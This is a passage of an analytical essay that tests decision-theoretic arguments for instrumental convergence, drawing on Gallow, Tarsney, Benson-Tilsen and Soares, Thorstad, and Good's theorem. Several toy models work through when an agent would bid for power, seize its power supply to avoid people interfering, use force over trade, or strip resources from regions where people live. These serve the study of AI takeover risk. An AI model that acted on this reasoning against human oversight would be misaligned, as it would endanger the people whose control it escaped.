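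No single plan has a probability above 1/2, so Proposition 3 still holds. But the probability of *waiting on the first day* can be much higher, because nine plans begin with waiting. This bias toward waiting shrinks as fewer plans remain. An agent that has reached day two takes b with probability 1/9, and an agent on day nine is equally likely to take the prize or wait.

This is Gallow's bias towards acts that allow more choices later. He uses Russian roulette to show that it differs from both a bias towards gaining power and a bias towards staying alive, though it sounds similar, since a dead agent makes no choices.

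### Russian roulette

Each round of Gallow's roulette game carries a 1 in 6 chance of death, and an agent that survives can take the safe option or play again. Gallow considers a resolute agent that is equally likely to choose any plan. Only one plan begins with the safe option, so he expects the agent to play at first.

The game must have a last round, because infinitely many plans cannot all be equally likely. If the agent can play at most twice, it has three plans: take the safe option now, play once and then stop, or play twice. If these plans are equally likely, the agent plays at least once with probability 2/3.

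But the plans should not be equally likely under Gallow's other assumptions. Taking the safe option now has only one possible outcome, while the other plans are gambles, so by the reasoning behind Proposition 4 the safe option should have a small advantage. We can calculate this advantage if we treat surviving after each number of rounds and dying in each round as separate outcomes, and draw their utilities independently from the same bell curve.

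| Maximum number of rounds | Safe option first, if all plans are equally likely | Safe option first, calculated from the utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 36% |
| 3 | 25% | 30% |

Gallow is therefore right about the direction of the effect, but treating all the plans as equally likely makes the effect look stronger than it is. In the two-round game, about 15% of the agents die, although all of them could have stayed alive.

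Gallow claims that a sophisticated agent would take the safe option more often than a resolute one. This is true if the resolute agent's plans are equally likely, as he supposes, but if we calculate the probabilities from the utilities in the table, both agents are equally likely to take the safe option. If a sophisticated agent survives the first round, nothing it cares about has changed, so it will do whatever its best plan prescribed. It therefore has no reason to plan around its later self.

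The result depends on what happens to agents that stay alive. In this game, the safe option leads to no further choices, while roulette leads to more. Suppose instead that the gun is just as dangerous but the agent can play only once, and if it is alive afterwards it picks one of three prizes, whether it played or not. It cares only about whether it dies and, if it lives, which prize it gets. Staying alive now gives the agent more choices, so roulette helps only an agent that would rather die than have its favourite prize. Dying is the best of the four outcomes with probability 1/4, so the agent takes the safe option 75% of the time.

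### What Gallow concludes

Gallow finds three biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards having more choices later and, in many simple cases, towards keeping one's desires. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false". In his view, the biases do not by themselves support Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

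He argues, in part, that these biases do not clearly favour the things on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its mind may not know what it will choose afterwards, so self-improvement could leave more to chance. If the agent is new and disruptive, protecting its life might also leave more to chance than ending it.

Gallow considers whether the same biases would lead an agent to eliminate humanity. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to bring it about could depend on how people respond, which is hard to predict. Such a world might also give the agent fewer choices, because other deliberating agents tend to force decisions on it. When a reader suggested that the biases favour getting rid of other agents, Gallow replied that even if they did, the probability would still be very low, since a probability above 1/n can be tiny.

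These replies are speculative, but they are enough to show that the argument from bias to catastrophe is incomplete. "Mostly false" is harder to justify. Gallow's reason is that, for most items on the list, there are decisions in which a random agent is no more likely to pursue the item than not. Bostrom's thesis is about a wide range of situations, so a few such decisions don't refute it. Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face, so he can't say how common such decisions are. Tarsney's description of the paper seems more accurate. He thinks it shows that convergent power-seeking lacks support but doesn't argue comprehensively against it.

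Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne qualify the result in a similar way. They take Gallow to show that some traditional arguments may fail if we know nothing about an AI system's goals, and they say that how strong such arguments are is still under investigation.

### An act that improves the agent's position

A reader of the online draft objected that none of Gallow's models contains an act like the ones on Bostrom's list. Better technology is supposed to help an agent pursue its goals later, but a one-off choice is not followed by any later choices. Gallow replied that he had extended his results to sequences of choices. A resolute agent in effect makes a single choice among plans, and for any two plans it is equally likely to prefer either.

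The reader answered that this compares the wrong things, because an agent could be equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair even if almost all of the best plans began with the same step. The reader is right. In Take or Wait, an agent is equally likely to prefer taking *a* immediately or waiting to take *b*, yet it waits on the first day nine times out of ten. Proposition 3 therefore doesn't show that random agents lack a bias towards improving their technology first.

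Gallow had already acknowledged two opposing biases. If improving technology opens up more choices, more plans will begin with it, which favors improving it, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He said he had no idea which bias was stronger. The reader then proposed removing both by making everything predictable and keeping the number of actions the same, so that better technology only makes each later action more effective.

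In a small example, a dial starts at 0. The agent first either improves its tools or does nothing, and then makes two moves, each up or down. Each move shifts the dial by 1, or by 5 if the agent has improved its tools. Every action has a fixed effect, and four sequences of moves can follow either first step.

| What the agent wants | Probability that it improves its tools |
|---|---|
| Any of the eight complete histories, with independent utilities from one bell curve | 50% |
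| The dial as high as possible, or as low as possible | 100% |
| The dial at exactly 2 | 0 |

The first row follows Gallow's assumptions. Better tools make no difference there because the utility of a history doesn't depend on where the dial ends up. An agent that wants an extreme position always improves its tools, since it can then reach 10 or −10 instead of 2 or −2. An agent that wants the dial at 2 can get there with two ordinary moves, but with better tools it could reach only −10, 0 or 10.

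So adding an act that makes the agent more effective produces convergence on that act only if we also assume something about the agent's goals. Thorstad draws this lesson from Gallow's work more generally, and argues that we cannot show that artificial agents will seek power in any problematic sense without more substantive assumptions about what they are like and what motivates them. For the dial, we have to assume that the agent wants results it cannot get without better tools.

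## Testing the claim that agents seek power and resources

Omohundro wrote in 2013 that "most goals require physical and computational resources" and that agents can usually get better outcomes with more of them. But better tools can also remove options. In the dial example, they hindered the agent that wanted the dial at 2 because they replaced the small moves with large ones. If the agent could still make small moves with its better tools, it could reach every position it could reach before, and no goal about the dial's final position would give it a reason not to improve its tools.

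Tarsney builds a general model on this idea. He compares two positions by what an agent could bring about from each, and works out when that comparison is enough to predict which position an agent with unknown goals would choose.

### What an agent can bring about

A position in Tarsney's model is a point in a decision tree, together with everything that can follow from it. It makes a set of lotteries available to the agent, one for each strategy the agent could adopt from there. The agent may also randomise, so if it can secure either prize a or prize b, its set also contains every lottery between the two.

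With three prizes, we can draw each lottery as a point in a triangle. The corners are the certain prizes, and the point in the middle is the lottery that gives each prize an equal chance. The lotteries available from a position form a region of the triangle. Because the agent can randomise, this region has no dents or holes.

A position is worth as much to an agent as the best lottery in its set. This assumes that the agent will keep the same goals and continue to maximise expected utility. It also assumes that the probabilities at each chance event are fixed in advance, which leaves out cases like Pay for Ignorance, where someone has predicted the agent's choice.

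### Four ways to have more power

On Tarsney's simplest definition, *inclusion*, position A gives an agent more power than position B if A offers every lottery available at B and others as well. He proves that an agent with randomly drawn goals chooses A with probability above one half. No agent does worse at A, because it can pick whatever it would have picked at B, and some agents do better. A lottery available only at A lies outside B's region, so we can draw a straight line between the lottery and the region. An agent whose utility rises as we cross that line toward the lottery prefers it to everything at B. Small changes to the agent's utilities don't alter this preference, so such goals have a positive probability under Tarsney's conditions. These agents all choose A, and so do at least half of the rest, since agents break ties at random.

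*Interiority* is a stricter condition. It requires every lottery available at B to lie inside A's region and not on its edge, so that A also offers slightly different lotteries in every direction. An agent with randomly drawn goals then chooses A with probability 1. Starting from the best lottery it could get at B, the agent can do better at A by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, unless it values all outcomes equally.

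Suppose a machine with one computer can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 0.5, leaving the other two at 0.25 each. With two computers, it can raise its chosen outcome to 0.6, leaving 0.2 for each of the others. Every agent with preferences would rather have two computers, but some want the second more than others do. The last column shows how high a risk of the worst outcome each agent would accept to have two.

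| Utilities of the three outcomes | One computer | Two computers | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 16.7% |
| 1, 0.9 and 0 | 0.725 | 0.78 | 7.1% |
| 1, 1 and 0 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.25% |

The last row is the least favourable case, so any agent with preferences would accept a risk of up to 6.25% to get the second computer. But that figure depends on how much the computer helps in this example. Tarsney's theorem guarantees only that the agent would accept some risk.

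These two definitions can't compare positions that lead to different outcomes. If one position offers a free choice between a and b, and another offers only c, neither set of outcomes includes the other. Yet the first position seems more powerful, and an agent with randomly drawn goals would choose it two times in three. Tarsney's other two definitions therefore use *permuted inclusion*, which allows us to relabel the outcomes in one set before comparing it with the other. If we swap the labels of a and c in the second set, it contains only a, which the first set also contains.

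Tarsney claims that an agent with randomly drawn goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position in this sense, but not always more likely. In his example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of these, so going down gives more power. But any agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and any agent with the opposite preference goes down. The extra lottery is useful only to agents that would have gone down without it.

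*Permuted interiority* requires the relabelled lotteries to lie inside the other set, so that an agent can improve on them by adjusting the probabilities slightly in any direction. Suppose B offers a single lottery, in which a has probability 0.5 and b and c have 0.25 each. A offers the same lottery with a and b swapped, and also lets the agent adjust the probabilities slightly. Most agents that prefer a to b choose B, and most that prefer b to a choose A. But an agent that is nearly indifferent between a and b chooses A because it can adjust the probabilities to get a lottery it prefers. Agents therefore choose A more than half the time, though not always.

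### A gap in the argument about relabelling

Tarsney's proof of the claim about permuted inclusion assumes that a relabelled set of lotteries is as likely to be better than the original as to be worse. This is true if the relabelling only swaps outcomes in pairs. Each agent then has an equally probable counterpart whose utilities for the swapped outcomes are exchanged, and if one prefers the original set, the other prefers the relabelled one.

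But the definition in his June 2025 manuscript allows any relabelling, including one that moves three labels round in a circle. Consider these two lotteries:

| | Prize a | Prize b | Prize c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery X | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Lottery Y | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Y is X with each probability moved one place to the right, so by the definition each gives at least as much power as the other, and agents should choose each half the time. But X is better than Y exactly when the agent values a more than the average of b and c. If agents have utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for the prizes, in random order, X is better whenever a is their first or second favourite, so two-thirds of them choose X. If their utilities are 1, 0.1 and 0, only a third do. Giving every other goal a tiny probability, as Tarsney's conditions require, barely changes these figures.

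The result for permuted interiority has the same gap. If agents that choose Y can shift a probability of up to 0.01 between prizes, Y's set contains a relabelled copy of X in its interior, but the shift is too small to change any of these choices.

Allowing only relabellings that swap outcomes in pairs fixes the problem. Thorstad says that the theorems of Turner and his colleagues include this restriction. With it in place, Tarsney's results are as follows.

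| Definition | What A must offer to give more power than B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery at B, and others | Above 1/2 |
| Interiority | Every lottery at B, with room to improve in every direction | 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, after swapping outcomes in pairs | At least 1/2 |
| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, after swapping outcomes in pairs | Above 1/2 |

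### Survival and all-purpose resources

Tarsney argues that survival is a special case of power. A dead agent can't act, so it has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. He assumes that a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival offers everything that death does and more. The lottery after death will also usually lie inside the region of lotteries available to a survivor, in which case any agent with preferences would rather survive.

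The assumption that a surviving agent can bring about any outcome that would follow its death is an idealisation. Suppose the pi machine wants as many digits as possible, whoever calculates them, and its owner will give its computer to a faster program only once the machine is gone. The machine can't get the extra digits that program would calculate by doing nothing. An agent might also care whether it exists. If the outcomes include whether it exists, a survivor can get the outcomes that follow its death only if it can end its life later.

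The idealisation is stronger for resources such as money, energy and computing power, because it requires that having more of the resource makes the agent better at achieving *any* end. Tarsney concedes that this makes the connection more tenuous. A large fortune makes some ends harder to achieve, such as living a quiet life. One set of options doesn't include another if it lacks even one of the other's options, and Tarsney thinks real choices almost always involve losses of this kind.

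Permuted inclusion can be used to compare two sets of options when neither contains the other. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, one of which is a quiet life. A poor agent can choose between a quiet life and one other outcome. A rich agent can choose that other outcome or any of the remaining eight, but not a quiet life. If we swap the quiet life with one of those eight, the rich agent's set contains everything in the poor agent's set and more. If all rankings of the outcomes are equally likely, an agent has an 80% chance of preferring to be rich. It has a 10% chance of preferring to be poor, because a quiet life is its favourite, and a 10% chance of being indifferent, because its favourite is the outcome available either way. This assumes that an agent is no more likely to favour a quiet life than any other outcome. A modeller who thinks otherwise would have to explain how the agent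 came to value it more.

### Two positions that no measure of power can rank

Even after relabelling, many pairs of positions remain unranked. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable. Unless we know more about agents' goals, any complete ranking will sometimes fail to predict which of two positions they are more likely to choose.

The proof uses two positions, illustrated here with four outcomes. In position A, the agent removes one outcome, and the other three become equally likely. In position B, the agent raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and the other three have a probability of 1/6 each. One kind of agent gives a single outcome utility 0 and the other three utility 1. Another kind gives a single outcome utility 1 and the other three utility 0.

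| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| One hated outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| One loved outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that hates one outcome chooses A and removes that outcome. An agent that loves one outcome chooses B, because A can only raise the chance of that outcome from 1/4 to 1/3. If nearly all agents are of the first kind, an agent will almost certainly choose A, and if nearly all are of the second kind, it will almost certainly choose B. Both populations can treat the outcomes alike and give every other goal a small positive probability, so both meet Tarsney's conditions. No ranking of A and B is therefore right for both populations, and ranking them equal is right for neither.

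A is better than B when the agent's two middling utilities add up to more than its highest and lowest. If the four utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, A is better exactly half the time. A modeller who used only that distribution would not notice how much the agent's choice depends on the distribution.

Tarsney suggests one natural measure of power and uses it to illustrate the problem. For every set of outcomes, we find the highest probability with which the agent could bring about something in that set, and then average these probabilities. A is better at ensuring that one of three given outcomes happens (a probability of 1 against 5/6), while B is better at bringing about a single given outcome (1/2 against 1/3). Over all 16 sets, both averages come to about 0.65. The measure can compare any two positions, but it rates these two as equal, even though agents could choose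 either one with any probability from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

Agents with other goals need other kinds of power. Tarsney describes agents that value most outcomes about equally, apart from a few outliers, and so need control over those outliers. Tarsney also describes agents whose utilities cluster near 0 and near 1. These agents mainly want to end up in the cluster near 1, and hardly care which outcome within it they get.

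### Why near-absolute power is different

Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. A position with absolute power makes every possible lottery available, so no agent can do better elsewhere. This comparison holds for any goal distribution, unlike the choice between A and B, which could go either way because each offered lotteries that the other lacked.

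An agent is unlikely to have absolute power, but Tarsney points out that small losses of control make only a small difference to expected utility. Suppose an agent could bring about any outcome with a probability of 0.99. If its best outcome has utility 1 and its worst has 0, its expected utility would be at least 0.99. It would turn down this power only if it already had an option with higher expected utility. The agent with one loved outcome gets at most 1/2 from A or B, so near-absolute power would about double its expected utility. The agent with one hated outcome already has a utility of 1 at position A, so it might decline, though accepting would lower its expected utility by at most 0.01.

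So an agent's goals matter less as the power on offer grows, but they still matter for agents that are already close to getting what they want. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence will be more useful for predicting AI systems that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be of little use for predicting future systems if they live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking it is risky.

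### Odds and costs

These comparisons assume that the agent can simply choose the more powerful position. Tarsney thinks the most interesting case is one where a bid for power would probably fail and failure would leave the agent worse off, but he defers those calculations to later work. A simple model gives some idea of the answer.

Suppose a bid for power succeeds with probability p and then secures the agent's best outcome, which has utility 1. Let s be the utility of staying in its present position and f the utility of failing. The agent makes the bid if

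p + (1 − p) × f > s.

If s and f are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the share of agents that make the bid is (1 + p)/2. If failure is worth 0 to every agent and s is still uniform, an agent makes the bid only if s is below p, so the share is p. If failure is worth 0 and the present position is worth 0.9, no agent makes the bid unless p exceeds 0.9.

| What the agent stands to lose | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
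|---|---|---|---|
| Present and failure have independent random utilities | 55% | 75% | 97.5% |
| Failure is worth 0, present has a random utility | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Failure is worth 0, present is worth 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In the first row, 55% of agents make a bid for power that fails nine times in ten. But 50% of all agents would make it even with no chance of success, because they prefer failure to their present situation, so the prospect of power adds only 5 percentage points. Most people who worry about power-seeking would expect failure to be bad for the agent, since it might be switched off or retrained. The other two rows fit that expectation better.

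When failure is worth 0, a lower chance of success (p) reduces the danger in two ways, because fewer agents try to gain power and fewer of those who try succeed. At p = 0.5, half of the agents try and half of those succeed, so 25% gain power. At p = 0.1, 10% try and 1% gain power. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, makes a similar argument about AI systems that might be able to threaten humanity but could not be confident of success. Their lower chance of success also gives them less reason to prefer conflict to cooperation. He treats the expected utility of cooperating as the main alternative to weigh against the prospects of aggression.

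An agent that already has many options has less to gain from the bid. Suppose it can already choose among ten outcomes with independent uniform utilities, and failure is still worth 0. It makes the bid only if all ten are worth less than p, which has probability p¹⁰. At p = 0.9, about 35% of agents make the bid, and at p = 0.5, only about one in a thousand does. So taking options away from an agent can make it more willing to gamble for power.

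An agent might also dislike the act of seeking power. Tarsney accepts that no position would then be certain to attract every agent, because a strong enough aversion can outweigh any advantage. He suspects that agents would still be more likely than not to choose power, since if we know nothing about their goals, an aversion to seeking it is no more probable than an attraction. Suppose a more powerful position is worth 0.1 more to an agent, and its attitude to seeking power adds a value between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. The agent then seeks power 55% of the time. If training lowers the whole range by 0.3, it does so 40% of the time. Tarsney's suspicion is reasonable if we know nothing about the agent's attitudes, but in this example a fairly mild trained aversion reverses the prediction.

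### Taking resources from a region

Tarsney's model does not describe how an agent acquires resources or what it does with them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models both. Its universe consists of a finite number of regions. At each step, the agent divides its stock of resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. An action can change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a utility to each region's final state and follows a strategy that maximizes the sum. Regions affect one another only through the shared stock.

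A *cheap lunch* is a course of action in a region that always returns the resources it uses and at some point also produces new ones. It is meant to represent things like solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. An agent is *indifferent* to a region if it assigns the same utility to all of the region's possible states.

The first theorem is that if a cheap lunch in such a region is compatible with some optimal strategy, then some optimal strategy produces resources there, since the agent loses nothing by doing so. The second theorem adds the assumption that the resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them. In that case, *every* optimal strategy produces resources in the region. This is because a strategy that gets nothing from the region can do no better elsewhere than the best result possible without the region's resources, and the region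 contributes the same utility whatever happens to it.

The third theorem covers agents that do care about the region. Suppose the difference between the best and worst states of the region is worth at most 3 to the agent. If the region's resources would raise the total elsewhere by more than 3, every optimal strategy still produces resources there. If they would raise it by only 2, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent may or may not leave the region alone.

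Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy universe of bits, each 0, 1 or X (disordered). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields a unit of energy. It can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose region g has four 0s and a weight of 1, and region h has four bits that the agent doesn't care about. If the agent uses only g, it can burn two bits and flip the other two, for a utility of 2. If it burns everything in h instead, it can flip all four bits in g, for a utility of 4.

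They prove a similar result for much larger universes. If the agent doesn't care about h and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as h has bits, every optimal strategy burns all of h's bits or all but one. If the agent does care about h, it leaves at most one 0 there and turns the rest into 1s or burns them. They conclude that, whatever its values, the agent does not leave h alone, and that people living there would be unlikely to get what they want.

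That is a little too strong even for the toy universe. If h starts with four 1s and has a weight of 2, the agent loses 2 by burning any one of them and gains at most 1 in region g, so it leaves h unchanged. Region h is safe only because it is already in the state the agent likes best and has enough weight to be worth preserving. A high weight on 1s would not protect people who need some 0s.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the results about indifference are unsurprising. He cares little about coffee beans, for example, and grinds them up every morning. He thinks the argument needs to show how agents that *do* care about humanity would behave, and the model shows only that they will make trade-offs. Almost everyone should sometimes move resources from one place to another. The argument for catastrophe requires trade-offs that drain enough resources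 to disempower humanity permanently, and he finds no support for this in the theorems. He is right, since the theorems establish only that the agent will take *some* resource-producing action in the region. The further result that the agent strips the region almost bare depends on the particular utility function in the bit universe.

Thorstad also points out that someone has to choose the weights. Designers could give a high weight to the region where people live, and the agent would then bring resources into it. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes the weight will be low. But in the bit universe, a high weight only makes the agent pursue more vigorously whatever it values in the region, so designers would also have to get those values right.

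The model also makes resources easier to take than they usually are. The agent can act in every region at once, so working in one never takes time away from another. Its utility depends only on the final state, so delay doesn't reduce it. Nobody resists unless the modeller builds resistance into the effects of the agent's actions. The model can represent Gallow's agent, which wanted a quart of milk as soon as possible, only if we add the time of delivery to the final state.

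Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue against the suggestion, which they attribute to the physicist Frank Tipler, that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They reply that an agent could take the energy available elsewhere and Earth's as well. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it stores about 100 million more on average. To show that the agent would leave this energy alone, one would have to show that collecting it would use more resources than it would provide. Their argument is correct for an agent that always has a use for more energy and cares about nothing on Earth. An agent with limited time might go elsewhere first, but it would still take Earth's energy later.

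### Agents that are easily satisfied or cautious

Many goals need only limited resources. Suppose the pi machine's goal is to get just 2 million digits, and it assigns a 99.9% probability to getting them. If failing at a bid for power would prevent this, the machine should try only if its chance of success is above 99.9%. But if failure would return it to its present position, it has nothing to lose and should try however small the chance. Limited goals therefore protect us when an agent has something to lose by seeking power, but Bostrom's agent that kept checking its 32 paperclips had nothing to lose.

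Another proposal is to build an agent that accepts any plan above a threshold instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that it would be safe, because building a powerful agent to pursue the goal would itself pass the threshold. If the agent picks at random among ten acceptable plans and one of them is to seek power, it will seek power 10% of the time, even though it doesn't need to. Whether satisficing helps depends on how the agent searches for plans, which the threshold doesn't determine.

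Thorstad suggests that designers could make agents averse to risk or cap their utility. Risk aversion can have a large effect. The risk-weighted agent described earlier, which squares the probability of the better result, values a bid with probability p of success at p² if failure is worth 0. If agents' present positions are random, the share that bids at p = 0.1 falls from 10% to 1%.

But a cautious agent prefers the safer option, and sometimes taking power is safer. Suppose the agent's present position gives it an even chance of an outcome worth 1 or 0, depending on whether people interfere with its work. By taking control of its power supply, it could get an outcome worth 0.45 for certain. An expected utility maximiser stays where it is, since 0.5 is more than 0.45. The risk-weighted agent values the present gamble at only 0.25, so it takes control.

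Thorstad also suggests that the agent estimate the probability that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by that probability or its square. Suppose a harmless act has a utility of 3, and a dangerous one has a utility of 10 but only a 0.2 probability of being judged not catastrophic. The dangerous act scores 2, or 0.4 if the probability is squared, so the agent chooses the harmless one. But if the dangerous act had a utility of 100, it would score 20 or 4, and the agent would choose it either way. Thorstad's alternative of ignoring any act whose probability falls below a threshold avoids this, because it excludes the act however high its utility. Both methods rely on the agent estimating the probability honestly and accurately.

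### When one agent's power reduces another's

An agent can seek power for itself without wanting to take it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all happen to want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them proposed other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's.

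This changes if they want different toppings and won't compromise. If one of them can guarantee mushrooms, nobody else can guarantee a pizza without mushrooms. Tarsney thinks that power must then be at least partly rivalrous, so an agent that seeks it will to some extent try to disempower others. He has not proved a theorem about when this happens and leaves the question for further research.

Whether an agent disempowers others by gaining power depends partly on what the power consists of and partly on the agent's goals. If there are ten computers and an agent takes seven, the others have at most three. If it discovers a faster algorithm and publishes it, everyone can do more. Thorstad observes that an agent could want to be in a better position to achieve its goals because it hopes to benefit humanity or save the whales. An agent that hopes to benefit humanity would defeat its own purpose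 if it disempowered people in a way that harmed them.

Even an agent that cares nothing for other people may gain more by trading with them than by robbing them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss earlier writers who thought trade and cooperation would also be convergent goals. In their model, an agent trades only as long as trading gains it more than taking resources by force. They think force would probably gain it more if it became much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

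How much more powerful the agent would have to be depends on the odds and on what its trading partners would go on to produce. Suppose trade would bring the agent 6 units of energy this year, while force would bring 10 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. An agent that wants as much energy as possible this year should choose force if its chance of success is above 0.6. If trade would bring another 6 units next year and force would leave nobody to trade with, trade would bring 12 over the two years, and the agent should prefer it even if force were certain to succeed. But if the agent could run its partners' power stations without them and get the same 6 units next year, successful force would bring 16, and force would be better if its chance of success were above 0.75.

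## Testing the claims about information and goal preservation

Tarsney counts information as a form of power, but an older theorem supports the claim that any rational agent wants to know more. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent with a decision to make. According to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, Savage had proved a version in 1954, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched one in two unpublished pages in the 1920s.

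### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can either choose an act now or first learn which of several possible results is true. Let P(e) be its credence in result e, and EU(A | e) the expected utility that act A would have after the agent learned e. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for all the results, so the best it can expect is

max over A of [ Σ P(e) × EU(A | e) ].

An agent that learns first can pick a different act for each result, so it expects

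Σ P(e) × [ max over A of EU(A | e) ].

For each possible result, the best act given that result is at least as good as the act the agent would have picked without knowing it. Averaging over the results preserves this ordering, so learning first is at least as good as choosing now. Learning first is strictly better if some possible result would make the agent prefer a different act.

For example, a safe act yields 6, and a risky act yields 10 or 0 with equal chance. The agent can find out for free whether the risky act would yield 10 or 0.

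| | Risky act would pay 10 | Risky act would pay 0 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe act | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Take the risky act | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Find out, then choose | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Finding out raises the agent's expected utility from 6 to 8, so the information is worth 2.

Less reliable information is worth less. Suppose a report on the risky act is right with probability 0.8. After a favourable report, the risky act is worth 8 and the agent takes it. After an unfavourable one, the agent takes the safe act and gets 6. The agent's expected utility is 7, compared with 6 without the report, so the report is worth 1. If the report is right with probability 0.6, a favourable report makes the risky act worth 6, no better than the safe act, and the report is worth nothing.

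This kind of report leaves the agent uncertain of the risky act's payoff but certain of the report's contents. Some evidence, such as a glimpse in poor light, may shift the agent's credences without making it certain of anything. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's result to such evidence.

### How many agents would gain?

An agent that never loses by learning something may still have no reason to learn it. Bostrom notes that information has no value to an agent that knows the information will never affect its decisions. To work out how often this happens in a simple case, we keep the safe act and the risky act but draw the utilities of the three outcomes independently from the same bell curve.

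Whatever it learns about the risky act, an agent takes the safe act if the safe outcome is its favourite and the risky act if the safe outcome is its least favourite. The information can change its choice only if it ranks the safe outcome in the middle, which has probability 1/3. Perfect information about the risky act has no value to the other two-thirds of agents.

The proportion rises if the same fact matters to many decisions. Suppose an agent will face five choices like this one, each with its own outcomes, and one fact settles how all five risky acts turn out. The probability that the fact would change at least one choice is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. The claim that agents want to know more is therefore more plausible for general knowledge an agent can use repeatedly than for a fact that matters to only one decision.

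### When finding out has a price

Good's theorem covers only free information. Ahmed and Salow explain in *Don't Look Now* that information is free only if getting it requires no money, no time and no missed opportunities, so the theorem doesn't recommend checking your tax return with every accountant. In the example above, an agent that had to give up 3 to find out would end with 8 − 3 = 5, and would do better to take the safe act immediately. Skyrms points out that even when information is free, if there were always more to learn and the agent could always postpone its decision, a policy of learning everything first would mean never acting.

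The theorem also assumes that getting the information doesn't change what the acts would achieve. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it, so it can't be used again.

Sometimes simply knowing something makes an agent worse off. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to the reader, or 2 if they already know who did it, and the biography is worth 6. A free plot summary would lower the value of the reader's best option from 10 to 6.

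The agent must also expect to use the information well. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who believed the sirens' song would make him stop thinking the rocks were dangerous. He didn't regard the change in his beliefs as learning, so Good's theorem gave him no reason to listen. An agent that expects someone to deceive it or tamper with its memory can have the same reason to avoid a message.

### When others react to what the agent knows

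Bostrom notes that the usual models of the value of information assume that other agents can't see into the agent's mind. Suppose the safe act is an insurance contract. The insurer guarantees the agent a result worth 6 in exchange for whatever the risky act pays. If the insurer sees that the agent has found out what the risky act would pay, it withdraws the offer, because the agent would insure only when the risky act was going to fail. That leaves the agent with the risky act, worth 5 on average, so the free information lowers its expected utility by 1. The agent would therefore rather remain ignorant and let the insurer see that it is.

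A predictor can create a similar problem without seeing whether the agent learns the information. In Pay for Ignorance, the agent paid 90 paperclips to avoid hearing a prediction. Skyrms has a simpler example based on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if the experimenter predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may look inside the opaque box for free before choosing, and the predictions are just as accurate for agents who look.

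An evidential agent knows that once it has looked inside the opaque box, it will take both boxes whatever it sees. Suppose the predictions are right 99% of the time. If the agent looks, its expected payoff is $1,000 plus 1% of $1,000,000, or $11,000. If it doesn't look, it takes only the opaque box, and its expected payoff is $990,000. It therefore turns down the free look.

Skyrms argues that Good's theorem still holds for causal agents as long as the agent learns only about the state of the world from the results. Schwarz doubts this because of a case he calls Rain. An agent chooses between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, or $2 in the white box if she expected it not to. The agent's credence that she expected it to look is 0.5.

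If the agent doesn't look, it takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it becomes confident that the predictor expected it to look, and it takes the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by the credences it had before looking. So a causal agent also prefers not to look, although the weather has nothing to do with the money. The derivation assumes that the agent learns only the result, but in Rain it also learns that it looked. Causal decision theory removes the problem with the opaque box but doesn't protect the agent from every kind of predictor.

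### Agents that would rather not know

Risk-weighted agents can refuse free information even when there is no predictor. Ahmed and Salow discuss such a case, which we can work through using the earlier agent that squares probabilities. That agent valued $1 million for certain at 1 and the lottery it turned down at 0.9901.

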